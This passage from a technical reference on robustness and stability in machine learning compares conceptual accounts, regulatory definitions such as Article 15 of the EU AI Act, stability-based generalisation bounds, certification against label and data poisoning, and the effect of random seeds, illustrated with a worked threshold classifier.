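The accounts differ most over that point of comparison. If a = 0.5 is the starting point and the surviving values are the domain, accuracy is not robust at a tolerance of 0.1, because it falls to 80% near both ends. Yu and Kumbier would report the interval and ask whether a spread of 20 points is acceptable for the purpose. Their approach suits cases where there is no reason to treat one value of a as the original. A fixed starting point makes more sense for inputs, where the undamaged photograph is the natural choice.

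Yu and Kumbier also distinguish stability from robustness. Statisticians have traditionally used "robustness" for how well a method performs across a range of data distributions, for example when extreme values are more common than the method assumes. Yu and Kumbier want a wider term that includes human decisions from the first question to the final chart, although they grant that stability is broadly about robustness. Their stability principle covers the choices about the task that Freiesleben and Grote leave out. For example, a biologist who wants to know what regulates a gene can measure which molecules bind near it or track how its activity varies with that of other genes, and the conclusion should be roughly the same either way. Performance on data from changed conditions belongs mostly to Yu and Kumbier's predictability principle, so the kind of robustness that most machine learning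 papers mean is not central to their account.

Yu and Kumbier call a perturbation "appropriate" if the analyst can justify it from knowledge of the field and of how the data were generated. The bootstrap, a common perturbation, makes a new data set by drawing cases at random from the old one, with repeats allowed. It is appropriate if the cases are roughly independent. In a series of daily measurements, where neighbouring days resemble each other, the analyst should draw whole blocks of days instead. Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, say "reasonable" instead of "appropriate" and give examples for each stage of an analysis, such as replacing British with Japanese health records or one learning algorithm with another. They also report a class exercise in which students cleaned the same medical data in very different ways.

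### Varying a model's assumptions in science

Long before machine learning, scientists used robustness analysis, in which they change something in a model and check whether its conclusion still holds. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) distinguishes three types by what the scientist changes. Parameter robustness concerns numerical settings. The economist Thomas Schelling placed members of two groups on a checkerboard and let them move. The groups separated even if each member wanted only a third of their neighbours to be from their own group, and researchers can test whether this still happens on a larger board or with more people. Structural robustness concerns the model's assumptions. Researchers tested simulations of scientists choosing between two theories by adding the assumption that scientists are slow to give up a favourite. Representational robustness concerns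 the kind of model. The Volterra principle states that harming predators and prey alike raises the prey's share of the total. It came from equations about whole populations, and Weisberg and Reisman later obtained it from simulations of individual animals.

These are all changes to the model, so they resemble process perturbations more than input perturbations. Changing a is a parameter change, allowing two thresholds instead of one would be a structural change, and replacing the threshold with a rule that copies the class of the nearest training point would be close to a representational change. However, Freiesleben and Grote point out that the purposes differ. Scientists compare several models to find a conclusion the models share, whereas machine learning researchers mostly test one model on varied data and tend to merge several good models to get better predictions.

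Philosophers disagree about what it proves when a conclusion survives changes to the model. The ecologist Richard Levins wrote in the 1960s that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that a conclusion shared by several models with different simplifications is probably not a product of any one simplification. Critics reply that agreement supports the conclusion only if there is reason to think the set includes a correct model. William Wimsatt, an early proponent, also warned of illusory robustness, which arises when the models are less independent than they seem. This warning applies to retraining, since ten networks trained on the same X-rays with different seeds may all learn to look for the same hooks. Their close agreement on the test images would then be a poor reason to trust them in another hospital.

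A failure to reproduce a result can be more useful than a success. Borg and colleagues used a different kind of simulation to test an earlier result about communication between scientists. They could not reproduce it, but they identified which assumptions were responsible and so narrowed down where the result applied.

### Who chooses the domain

Robustness is easy to claim when the definition lets a team choose the domain and the tolerance. The threshold classifier passes when *a* ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 but fails when it ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, so a team that wants a favourable result can report the narrower range. It can also raise the tolerance to 0.2, which lets the classifier pass for every *a* above 0 and up to 1.

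Freiesleben and Grote accept that the user has to choose the domain. No-free-lunch theorems show that any model does worse on some data, so no model would be robust if the domain included all possible changes. The user should ask which changes might happen and which worst case needs a guarantee. Tolerance also depends on the use, and should be much smaller for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan argue a little more firmly that what one can reasonably expect in the context determines the domain, and how serious errors would be determines the tolerance.

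Yu and Kumbier answer the same objection to their own account. They admit that the choice of perturbations is subjective, but argue that ordinary statistics has the same problem, since its error bars depend on a probability model that an analyst chose, often without justifying it. They propose that researchers write down their reasons for each perturbation so that others can dispute them.

This is a fair answer, though it helps more with inputs than with the modelling process. A team can look up or measure how far its instrument can be off and set the domain for input errors accordingly. No measurement gives the right range for a, because that range consists of the values other competent teams might have chosen, and people in the field may disagree about those. Discarding values that predict badly sets some limits (0.2 and 0.8 in the example), but they depend on how strict the team is about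 errors.

### Whether a function needs causal language

Once the training and test data are fixed, the accuracy of the threshold classifier is a function of a. It can be computed at a = 0.3 without mentioning causes, which raises the question of what the do-operator adds.

Freiesleben and Grote reply that models run on physical machines, and that researchers test them by experiment instead of analysing them as formulas. They also argue that a causal description of a pure function is correct, if heavy-handed, and that only a causal analysis makes sense wherever other causal links exist. The point about physical machines is not very convincing for the threshold classifier, whose accuracy doesn't depend on the computer, but it is more convincing for neural networks. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, compare training to natural systems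 in which small initial differences can become large. In practice, researchers who want to know how a new seed changes a large network have to train it again, much as they would run an experiment.

General definitions without causal language do exist. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, a tutorial for wireless engineers, consider a cost h that depends on an uncertain factor ξ, which can be an input, past data or a description of the environment. If ξ₀ is the actual value of the factor and Ξ the set of its possible values, robustness requires two things:

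|h(ξ) − h(ξ₀)| ≤ l · ε for every ξ within a distance ε of ξ₀

h(ξ) ≤ c for every ξ in Ξ

The number l measures how strongly the cost reacts, and c, which Wang and colleagues call t, is the highest acceptable cost. For the threshold classifier, let h be the share of errors and ξ the hyperparameter a, with ξ₀ = 0.5. With ε = 0.2, l = 0.5 and c = 0.1, both conditions hold for a from 0.3 to 0.7, as they do under the causal definition.

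This version is stricter in one respect. The classifier that always answers class 0 has an accuracy of 50% whatever the value of a, so it is robust under Freiesleben and Grote's formula. But its cost is always 0.5, so it fails the second condition for any c below 0.5. Wang and colleagues also distinguish one-sided robustness, where only a rise in cost counts against the system, from two-sided robustness, where any change in cost does. The causal definition with an ordinary distance is two-sided, so a team that starts from a = 0.2 and finds that a = 0.5 raises accuracy from 80% to 100% would have to report that its accuracy is not robust.

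Causal language is therefore unnecessary when one person controls everything and changes one item at a time, but it is needed when the evidence comes from comparing situations that already differ. Suppose a classifier does worse in a hospital that has a new X-ray machine and also treats older patients. The difference in accuracy doesn't show the effect of the machine alone, which is the quantity the do-operator specifies. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, instead uses data from varied or disturbed conditions to look for causes and for predictions that hold up when conditions change. Robustness to small changes in the inputs of a fixed classifier can be defined without causes, and Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, express it in modal logic.

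### Generalisation and uncertainty

A more basic objection is that robustness is only a new name for something machine learning already measures, such as generalisation, which is good performance on new cases from the same distribution as the training data. Freiesleben and Grote reply that robustness, unlike generalisation, concerns a world that changes. They also reject generalisation to other distributions as a substitute, because the term usually leaves open which distributions count and how large a drop in performance is acceptable, and because it applies only to performance, not to other targets such as explanations.

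They call ordinary generalisation a necessary condition for robustness, but that doesn't follow from their formula, as the classifier that always answers class 0 shows. They also make the more defensible claim that analysing robustness is worthwhile only for a model that already performs well enough. Yu and Kumbier apply the same requirement by discarding models that predict badly before they look at stability.

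Another candidate is extrapolation, which means predicting for cases outside the range of the training data. Freiesleben and Grote point out that extrapolation assumes a constant relation between features and classes, and robustness does not. In the last section's example, objects measuring 5.2 and 5.6 at the second site belonged to class 0, while an object measuring 5.4 at the first site belonged to class 1. No rule with a single threshold can label all three correctly. The drop in accuracy at the second site is thus a question of robustness, but it is unrelated to distance from the training data.

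Researchers often measure robustness as if it were generalisation, by computing accuracy on a shifted test set. Carvalho, Buhmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* that this practice has no theoretical justification, and they propose a separate measure derived from a theory of model validation.

Uncertainty quantification is closer to robustness. It estimates how much a result might vary given what is unknown about the data, the training run or the conditions of use. It has the same targets, and the unknowns correspond to modifiers. The main difference is that it weights each possibility by how likely it is, while in robustness every change in the domain counts equally. Suppose a team trains its threshold classifier with a = 0.5, but one time in a hundred a typing error changes this to 0.1, which lowers accuracy to 80%. The average accuracy is 99.8%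 and the standard deviation is about 2 points, so the uncertainty is small. But if the domain includes the typing error, accuracy is not robust at a tolerance of 0.1.

Freiesleben and Grote argue that uncertainty estimates are most useful for single predictions, where a doctor may want to know how confident the model is about one patient. They recommend robustness for the model as a whole, because uncertainty estimates need probabilities, and there is often no sensible way to assign a probability to a learning algorithm or to a future hospital.

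Yu and Kumbier's perturbation intervals are a mixture of the two. Like an uncertainty estimate, an interval shows how far results spread, but the analyst has to justify each perturbation without having to say how probable it is. Percentiles still need weights, though. The interval from 80% to 100% above came from weighting all surviving values of a equally. If most teams choose a value near 0.5, weighting by popularity would give a narrower interval. Yu and Kumbier mention hacking intervals, which avoid this problem by running from the lowest to the highest result that any acceptable analysis could produce.

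### Robustness in law and in standards

Official definitions usually specify less than either account. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines robustness in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". The wording comes from an international standard. The definition specifies performance as the target, but no particular modifier, domain or tolerance. NIST's explanation mentions unexpected settings and unanticipated uses, which are changes after deployment. NIST also treats "robustness" and "generalizability" as synonyms, which Freiesleben and Grote reject. It puts deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples and the poisoning of training data, under a separate heading, security and resilience. NIST is currently revising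 the framework.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) quotes a stronger definition from a European technical report on neural networks, which describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". Taken literally, this is too strict, because no classifier keeps its performance under all circumstances. The earlier definition is too loose, because nearly every classifier keeps its performance under some variety of circumstances.

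The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding robustness rules for high-risk systems, such as those in healthcare, education and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must design these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle. The properties that must stay stable therefore include more than accuracy as this reference uses the term. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that "accuracy" in the Act means the ability to perform the intended task, and that providers choose and justify their own metrics.

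Article 15 mentions several modifiers, under two headings.

| Heading in Article 15 | Modifier | Inputs or process |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment | either |
| Robustness | the system's own outputs, when it goes on learning from them | both |
| Cybersecurity | manipulated training data | process |
| Cybersecurity | manipulated pre-trained components | process |
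| Cybersecurity | inputs designed to cause a mistake | inputs |

The Act thus covers some changes to the modelling process, but the clearest cases are deliberate attacks, which come under cybersecurity. Article 15 has no explicit reference to a new seed, a different hyperparameter or an ordinary change in the training data. A regulator could perhaps read the duty to perform consistently throughout the lifecycle as covering a retrained version of the same product, but the text is unclear on this. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which sorts the Act's requirements into a list of risks, has one entry for lack of robustness and a separate one for model poisoning.

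Article 15 gives no numbers for the domain or the tolerance either. It only obliges the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Tamponi and colleagues argue that detailed standards should supply the missing parts for each field of use. They simplify Freiesleben and Grote's four parts to "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". Their examples show that even the choice of target depends on the use. A video filter for children should above all block every harmful video, even if it also blocks some harmless ones, whereas a shoplifting detector may be allowed some false alarms if it misses few thieves.

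In simplifying, however, they narrow the modifier to the inputs. They describe robustness evaluation as perturbing the inputs of a fully trained and tested system, and they treat hyperparameters and training data as influences on how well the system withstands those perturbations. They cite Freiesleben and Grote for a definition in terms of variations in input data, although the original allows any earlier part of the process to be the modifier. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) adopts a similar definition, in which a trained model's performance must stay within an acceptable tolerance under specified changes to its input data. A provider who follows such definitions could test the threshold classifier thoroughly at t = 5 and never find out that a slightly different training set would have moved the threshold.

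## Changing the training data

Only two of the six training points, 3 and 7, determine the threshold, so removing 1, 2, 8 or 9 would not change it. If the team had never collected the point 3, the largest point of class 0 would be 2 and the threshold would be (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5. The classifier would then mislabel the object at 4.6, and its accuracy on the ten test objects would be 90% instead of 100%. Without the point 7, the threshold would be 5.5, the classifier would mislabel the object at 5.4, and its accuracy would again be 90%.

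A learning algorithm is stable if its results change little when its training data change slightly. In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) studied the smallest such change, removing one example, by comparing the classifiers trained with and without it. Replacing an example means removing one and adding another, so it can change the result at most twice as much.

### Hypothesis, error and uniform stability

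Let m be the number of training examples, A(S) the classifier that the algorithm produces from the training set S, and S−i the same set without its i-th example. The loss ℓ(f, z) measures how badly a classifier f does on a case z = (x, y). The 0-1 loss is 0 if the label is right and 1 if it is wrong. R(S) is the average loss of A(S) on new cases. An algorithm has stability β, where a smaller β means more stable, in one of these senses:

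- Hypothesis stability: the average of |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S−i), z)| over random training sets S and new cases z is at most β, for every i.
- Error stability: |R(S) − R(S−i)| ≤ β for every S and every i.
- Uniform stability: |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S−i), z)| ≤ β for every S, every i and every z.

With the 0-1 loss, R(S) is the classifier's true error rate, or 1 minus its true accuracy. Error stability therefore limits how much its true accuracy can change. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target is accuracy, the modifier is the training set, the domain is the removal of any one example and the tolerance is β.

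Suppose the ten test objects are the only cases that occur and are equally likely, so that accuracy on them is the true accuracy.

| Point removed | Threshold | Change in accuracy | Largest change in loss on one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 1 (at 4.6) |
| 7 | 5.5 | 0.1 | 1 (at 5.4) |
| 1, 2, 8 or 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy never changes by more than 0.1, but the loss at 4.6 goes from 0 to 1, so the uniform β is 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that this happens to nearly every algorithm under the 0-1 loss, because the uniform β can only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the algorithm always returns the same function.

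Hypothesis stability averages over cases, as error stability does, but it doesn't let changes cancel. If there were an eleventh object at 4.8 in class 1, the original classifier would mislabel it, while the classifier trained without the point 3 would label it correctly but mislabel 4.6. Both classifiers would have an accuracy of 10/11, but their losses would differ on two objects.

The figure of 0.1 applies only to this training set, whereas error stability covers all training sets. If the class 0 points had been 1, 1 and 3, removing 3 would have moved the threshold to 4 and caused two more test objects to be misclassified. This can happen in larger training sets too, because all but one of the class 0 examples could still be at 1. In a large random training set, however, the values nearest the gap usually occur several times, so removing one copy does not move the threshold. Hypothesis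 stability averages over training sets, so it gives these unusual sets little weight.

The k-nearest-neighbour rule shows how much the averaging helps. It labels a case by a vote among the k most similar training examples, so removing an example can change the label only if it is one of those k. In a random training set of m examples, the probability that a given example is among the k is k/m, or 0.05% with five neighbours and 10,000 examples. The rule therefore has good hypothesis stability, although one removal can still flip a close vote.

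### Why stability implies generalisation

Bousquet and Elisseeff wanted stability mainly as a way to predict performance on new cases. Suppose an algorithm has uniform stability β and its loss never exceeds M. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

R ≤ R_train + 2β + (4mβ + M) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

where R_train is the average loss on the training examples themselves.

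Let z be a training example and z′ a new case from the same source. Chance alone decided which of them was in the training set, so the real classifier's average loss at z equals the average loss at z′ of the classifier that would have resulted from training on z′ instead of z. The two classifiers' training sets differ by one example, so their losses at z′ differ by at most 2β. The average loss on new cases is therefore at most 2β above the average loss on training examples.

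The remaining step is to show that the gap is rarely much larger than its average. Replacing one training example can change the gap by at most 4β + M/m. By McDiarmid's theorem, a quantity that depends on many independent examples almost always stays close to its average if no single example can change it much.

If m = 10,000, M = 1, δ = 0.05 and β = 1/m, the loss on new cases exceeds the training loss by at most 0.061. If β is 0.01 instead, the bound is 4.9, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1. The bound is therefore informative only if β shrinks about as fast as 1/m.

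For classification, the 0-1 loss rules this out, so Bousquet and Elisseeff replace it with a loss that changes gradually. The algorithm must produce a score whose sign gives the label. The loss is 1 if the score has the wrong sign, 0 if it is right by at least a margin γ, and falls linearly in between. Since this loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, a bound on it also bounds the error rate. For the threshold classifier, the score is x − t. Removing the point 3 changes every score by 0.5, and with γ = 1 the loss at 4.6 rises from 0.6 to 1, while the 0-1 loss rises from 0 to 1.

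Hypothesis stability also gives a bound, which is looser but works with the 0-1 loss. It limits how far the true error rate can exceed the leave-one-out error, which is the error rate when each training example in turn is held out and used as a test. For the five-nearest-neighbour rule with 10,000 training examples, the true error rate is at most 15 percentage points above the leave-one-out error, with 95% probability.

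### Regularised learning

Regularised algorithms have a known stability constant. They choose the function g that minimises

(average loss of g on the training examples) + λ‖g‖²

where ‖g‖ measures the size of the function's weights and λ is a hyperparameter that sets how heavily size counts. If σ is the most that the loss can change per unit of score, and κ limits the size of the inputs, then for convex (bowl-shaped) losses

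β ≤ σ²κ² / (2λm)

Each example contributes only 1/m of the average loss, and the penalty limits how far the solution can move, so removing one example can shift the solution only slightly. Doubling either the number of examples or λ halves the constant.

A support vector machine, which fits a boundary with a wide margin on both sides, is an algorithm of this type with σ = 1. With κ = 1, λ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, removing one example changes any score by at most 0.0005. The resulting bound still allows a gap of 26 percentage points between the training loss and the error rate on new cases, or 2.6 points with a million examples. A larger λ would tighten the bound but make the classifier fit the training data less well. Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that a uniformly stable algorithm must allow a significant number of training errors.

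The midpoint rule is the rule a support vector machine would follow with one feature and no tolerance for training errors. It is not uniformly stable even in its scores. If one example of class 0 is at 4.6 and all the others in that class are at 1, removing the one at 4.6 moves the threshold by 1.8, however many examples there are. Bousquet and Elisseeff also leave out the constant term of the support vector machine's score, and the threshold is such a term.

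### Algorithmic robustness

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, define a property that they call algorithmic robustness. Despite the name, it is hard to place among changes to the modelling process. Before training, someone divides the set of all possible cases into K cells. An algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if, for every training example s and every case z in the same cell,

|ℓ(A(S), s) − ℓ(A(S), z)| ≤ ε

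The value of ε may depend on the training set, but the cells may not.

Suppose x always lies between 0 and 10, and the cells are the ten intervals of length 1, each split by true class, so K = 20. The training point 3 shares a cell with all class 0 cases from 3 up to 4, and the threshold classifier labels all of these correctly. The same holds for the other five training points, so ε = 0. The test objects at 4, 4.6, 5.4 and 6 lie in cells without training points, so the definition does not constrain the loss on them.

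After the point 3 is removed, the threshold is 4.5 and ε is still 0, although the label of the object at 4.6 has changed. Xu and Mannor describe the property as implying a lack of sensitivity to small disturbances in the training data, but they define it without comparing two training sets. Both losses in their formula come from the same classifier, applied to different cases. They distinguish the property from stability, which requires similar classifiers from nearly identical training sets, whereas algorithmic robustness requires similar performance on a test case and a nearby training case. Their definition therefore concerns changes to inputs around the training examples, and it describes a property of the algorithm only because it covers whatever classifier the algorithm returns.

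It implies a generalisation bound too. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between training loss and expected loss is at most

ε + M · √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / m)

New cases have nearly the same loss as the training examples in the same cell. When there are many examples per cell, the training set is also divided among the cells in nearly the same proportions as new cases. With 20 cells, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the second term is 5.8 points. With six examples it is far above 100%, which is appropriate because four of the ten test objects are in cells with no training examples.

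The number of cells is a serious problem for images. Splitting the range of each of a CIFAR-10 photograph's 3,072 numbers in half produces 2^3072 cells. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, proved a version of the bound that depends mainly on how many cells contain training examples, with the total number of cells, K, only inside a logarithm. This greatly improves the bound when the data cluster in a few cells. But the logarithm of 2^3072 is still about 2,130, and with 50,000 photographs the new bound exceeds 100% as soon as three cells are occupied. A useful result would require first converting each photograph into far fewer numbers, which the theorem allows as long as the conversion is fixed in advance.

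*Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024) criticises ε instead. Under the 0-1 loss, ε is 1 if the classifier gets a training example right and another case in the same cell wrong, or vice versa. The paper argues too strongly that where classes overlap, this happens even to the best possible classifier, whatever the cells. With a threshold of 5, cells that separate cases by true class and by side of the threshold give ε = 0, however much the classes overlap. But nobody knows the final threshold before training, so in practice it will often cut through an occupied cell.

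Than and colleagues replace the worst cell with an average over cells, weighted by the number of training examples in each. Two of their bounds were often informative for neural networks trained on ImageNet. Both bounds apply to one trained model and assume nothing about the algorithm that produced it, so they no longer have any connection with the modelling process.

### The accuracy cost of stability

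An algorithm that ignores its data is perfectly stable. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (Chakraborty, Luo and Barber, 2026) calculates how much accuracy an estimate must lose to reach a given level of stability. Accuracy here means a small squared error in estimating a number, not the share of correct labels.

The simplest case Chakraborty and colleagues consider is estimating the average of a population, whose values lie between −1 and 1, from m random values. Replacing one value moves the sample average by at most 2/m. Requiring only this much stability does not reduce accuracy, and with 10,000 values the best possible estimator has a worst-case squared error of about 0.0001. If the estimate may move by at most 1/m, the worst-case squared error rises to 0.25. The best estimator is then half the sample average, which gives about 0.5 when the true value is 1.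 Always answering zero has a worst-case squared error of 1. They call this large rise in error, caused by only halving the allowed movement, a sharp transition.

When data contain occasional very large values, a single value can move the average by any amount. To limit the effect of every value, the estimator has to discard values beyond a cut-off. A stricter limit means discarding more, so the error rises gradually. If the squares of the values have a bounded average, the limit can be tightened only to about 1/√m, not 1/m, before the error grows. If the requirement limits the average effect of removing a value instead of the worst effect, it can be tightened to about 1/m without adding error, even for these data. The worst-case and average requirements differ similarly in estimating a curve from noisy points, but not in estimating a long list of averages that are mostly zero.

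Given these results, it is risky to treat a smaller β as better in itself. The results do not apply directly to the threshold classifier, whose accuracy can stay at 100% while its threshold moves anywhere between 4.6 and 5.4.

### Averaging many models

Bagging trains the same algorithm on many random subsets of the training data and averages the outputs. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, developed a general theory of how averaging makes an algorithm stable, which includes an earlier guarantee for bagging by Soloff and colleagues. Let p be the probability that a random subset contains a given example. For any algorithm with outputs between 0 and 1, the squared change in the averaged output, itself averaged over which example is removed, is at most

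(1 / (4(m − 1))) · p / (1 − p)

With 10,000 examples and subsets of half the data, the typical change is at most 0.005. The guarantee holds for any original algorithm, however unstable.

The threshold classifier is small enough to check by hand. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six training points, and each choice produces a threshold. Let the output for an object be the share of the 15 classifiers that assign it to class 1.

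| Output for the object at 4.6 | One classifier | Average of subsets of four |
|---|---|---|
| All six training points | 0 | 0.27 |
| Without the point 3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Squared change, averaged over the six removals | 0.167 | 0.062 |
| Guaranteed limit | none | 0.1 |

Averaging makes the output much more stable, but the guarantee covers the averaged output, and a label based on that output can still jump from one class to another. If the team labels objects by majority vote, the object at 4.6 still moves from class 0 to class 1 when the point 3 is missing, and accuracy still falls to 90%.

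The same theory covers other disturbances. For example, averaging an algorithm's output over copies of the data with added noise protects against corruption of a few values. Barber and Samworth leave open how far averaging moves the output from that of the original algorithm, which determines how much accuracy is lost.

### Certificates for altered training data

Stability usually concerns how changing one training example affects a model's average behaviour. A certificate for training data covers changes to more examples, but applies to one test case at a time. It is a proof that the classifier would give that case the same label after training on any data set that differs from the actual one by at most ρ examples.

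Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get such certificates by splitting the training set into k parts, training a separate classifier on each part, and taking a vote among the classifiers. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so adding or removing an example affects one part and therefore at most one vote. If 30 of 50 classifiers vote for "cat" and 11 for the runner-up, "dog", nine additions or removals cannot change the result, because each can move at most one vote from "cat" to "dog". Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

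The six training points can, for example, be split by their remainder after division by 3 into {1, 7}, {2, 8} and {3, 9}, which give thresholds of 4, 5 and 6. The majority vote labels all ten test objects correctly. For seven of them the vote is unanimous, so one addition or removal cannot change the label. For 4, 4.6 and 5.4 the vote is two to one, and there is no guarantee. Certified accuracy, the share of cases that are both correctly labelled and certified, is therefore 70% for one change. The accuracy after any single change is at least 80%, as long as each part still produces a threshold or a constant label, because a change that moves 4 and 4.6 into class 1 can't also move 5.4 into class 0. Like robust accuracy for changed inputs, certified accuracy allows a different harmful change for each case.

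Each classifier trains on only a fraction of the data, which lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, the vote was 70.16% accurate, and half of the test photographs had certificates against nine additions or removals. With 1,000 parts, accuracy fell to 44.52%. Changes to labels alone are much easier to handle, since all the classifiers can share features learned from the unlabelled photographs. For label changes, the vote with 1,000 parts was 89.02% accurate, and half of the test photographs had certificates against 392 changed labels.

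Levine and Feizi's method assumes that one changed example can always flip a classifier's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead compute how many labels must change to flip each classifier's vote, and combine these numbers into a certificate for the whole group. Dividing the data into many parts therefore matters less. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, 10 parts gave a median of 219 certified label changes, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. In several comparisons, a single model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than a vote among models of the same kind. One of these single models was still certified on some photographs against 1,000 label changes, or 2% of the training set.

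Levine and Feizi also make training deterministic. They sort the examples in each part before training and give each part its own fixed seed, because otherwise the same data could produce different votes. Their guarantee therefore covers changes to S with ξ held constant.

### Large neural networks

Most of this theory does not apply to the neural networks now in use. Bousquet and Elisseeff consider only deterministic algorithms whose output does not depend on the order of the examples, and neural network training usually meets neither condition. Their constant for regularised learning requires a convex objective, but a deep network's loss is not convex in its weights. They also say that their method is unsuited to algorithms that simply minimise the training error, and large networks often fit nearly all their training examples. Large networks may still be stable, but these theorems give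 no useful β for them.

Barber and Samworth note that an algorithm may look stable in experiments, but that experiments are known to be unable to certify stability when data are limited. Finding Xu and Mannor's ε is no easier because, as Than and colleagues point out, it would require considering every outcome of random training.

Exact certificates exist for networks of infinite width, which behave like kernel regression, a simpler method, or like a support vector machine, depending on the loss. Real networks get closer to this behaviour as their layers get wider, so the certificates of Mohgaonkar and colleagues become exact only in the limit of infinite width. Their CIFAR-10 networks also had a single hidden layer with no non-linear step, on top of features that another network had already learned. The alternative for networks of finite width is to track how far the weights could move during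 training. Researchers have tried this only on small networks, and in tasks with many classes the bounds become useless after a few training steps.

Bagging and voting apply to networks of any size, but they require training many models and guarantee the stability of the ensemble, not of its individual models. For a single large network, a team can only retrain with some data removed and compare the results. This may not isolate the effect of one example, because accuracy also varies with the random seed, as it did in Jordan's runs.

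## Changing seeds, hyperparameters and data preparation

The threshold classifier has no random seed, because its learning algorithm always puts the threshold halfway between 3 and 7. Suppose a second version of the algorithm instead picks a random threshold between 3 and 7, with every point equally likely. The training data and the ten test objects stay the same, but accuracy now depends on the seed.

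| Threshold | Share of seeds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| between 4.6 and 5.4 | 20% | 100% |
| between 4 and 4.6, or 5.4 and 6 | 30% | 90% |
| between 3 and 4, or 6 and 7 | 50% | 80% |

The average accuracy is 87% and the standard deviation is 7.8 points. No single run represents the algorithm, so a definition of robustness to the seed has to refer to the whole distribution of accuracies. One option is to limit the spread. If accuracy(ξ) is the accuracy of the run with seed ξ, the algorithm is robust when

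standard deviation of accuracy(ξ) over all seeds ≤ α

The other option is to require a high lower quantile, which means that nearly every run reaches some minimum accuracy c:

P(accuracy(ξ) ≥ c) ≥ 1 − p

With p = 0.05, the random-threshold algorithm meets this condition for c = 80% but not for c = 90%, because half of its runs fall below 90%. An algorithm that always returns the constant classifier g has a spread of zero but fails the second condition for any c above 50%. Researchers often report only the spread. For example, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) defines stability as how much random choices change a metric, and measures it by the standard deviation.

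The spread can also hide a few very bad runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) analyses a public collection of 1,000 small networks that differ only in their seed. Their mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs was 48.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.36 points, but the worst network was 8 points, or nearly six standard deviations, below the median. A normal distribution would almost never produce such a low result in 1,000 runs. A lower quantile reveals such runs, but measuring it takes more training. Ten runs have a 60% chance of missing the worst 5% of seeds, and a team needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them.

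The same training recipe can be stable on one task and unstable on another. Knopov and Shvai also examined 25 copies of BERT, an older language model, that differ in the seed of their original training. After identical further training, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 points on one test of language understanding, 0.5 on a second and 6.1 on a third. On the second test, which has 872 examples, the coin-toss formula gives a standard deviation of 0.9 points, nearly twice the spread between runs. The formula describes how accuracy would change with new test examples, whereas these models all answered the same ones, and 82% of the examples were answered correctly by every model. A larger test set reduces the uncertainty due to the choice of examples, but reducing the uncertainty due to the seed requires more training runs.

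Picking the best seed does not solve the problem. Le and Cao describe Jordan's finding that seeds which did better on one set of test data did almost no better on another, with a correlation of only 3.1%.

### Where the variation comes from

Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much each random choice contributes to the variation. They used five tasks, including CIFAR-10, two language tests and a problem from immunology. For each source of randomness, they trained 200 times, varying only that source. Drawing a new sample of the data caused the most variation. New starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance (the square of the standard deviation), and changing the order of the training examples had a similar effect. The researchers also repeated three common kinds of hyperparameter search 20 times each with everything else fixed. On average, the searches caused as much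 variance as the starting weights.

The largest source of variation is only partly a change to the modelling process. Each new sample changed both the training set and the test set, which consisted of the examples left out of the sample. The resulting spread was close to what the coin-toss formula predicts from the size of the test set, so much of it probably came from measuring accuracy on different examples, not from changes in the classifier.

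The contributions of individual sources of nondeterminism also don't add up to the total variability. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer network 100 times on CIFAR-10 for each source.

| What changed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 |
| Order of the training photographs | 0.25 |
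| Random cropping and flipping of the photographs | 0.23 |
| Tiny differences in how the software library does its arithmetic | 0.22 |
| All of these | 0.26 |
| One starting weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 |

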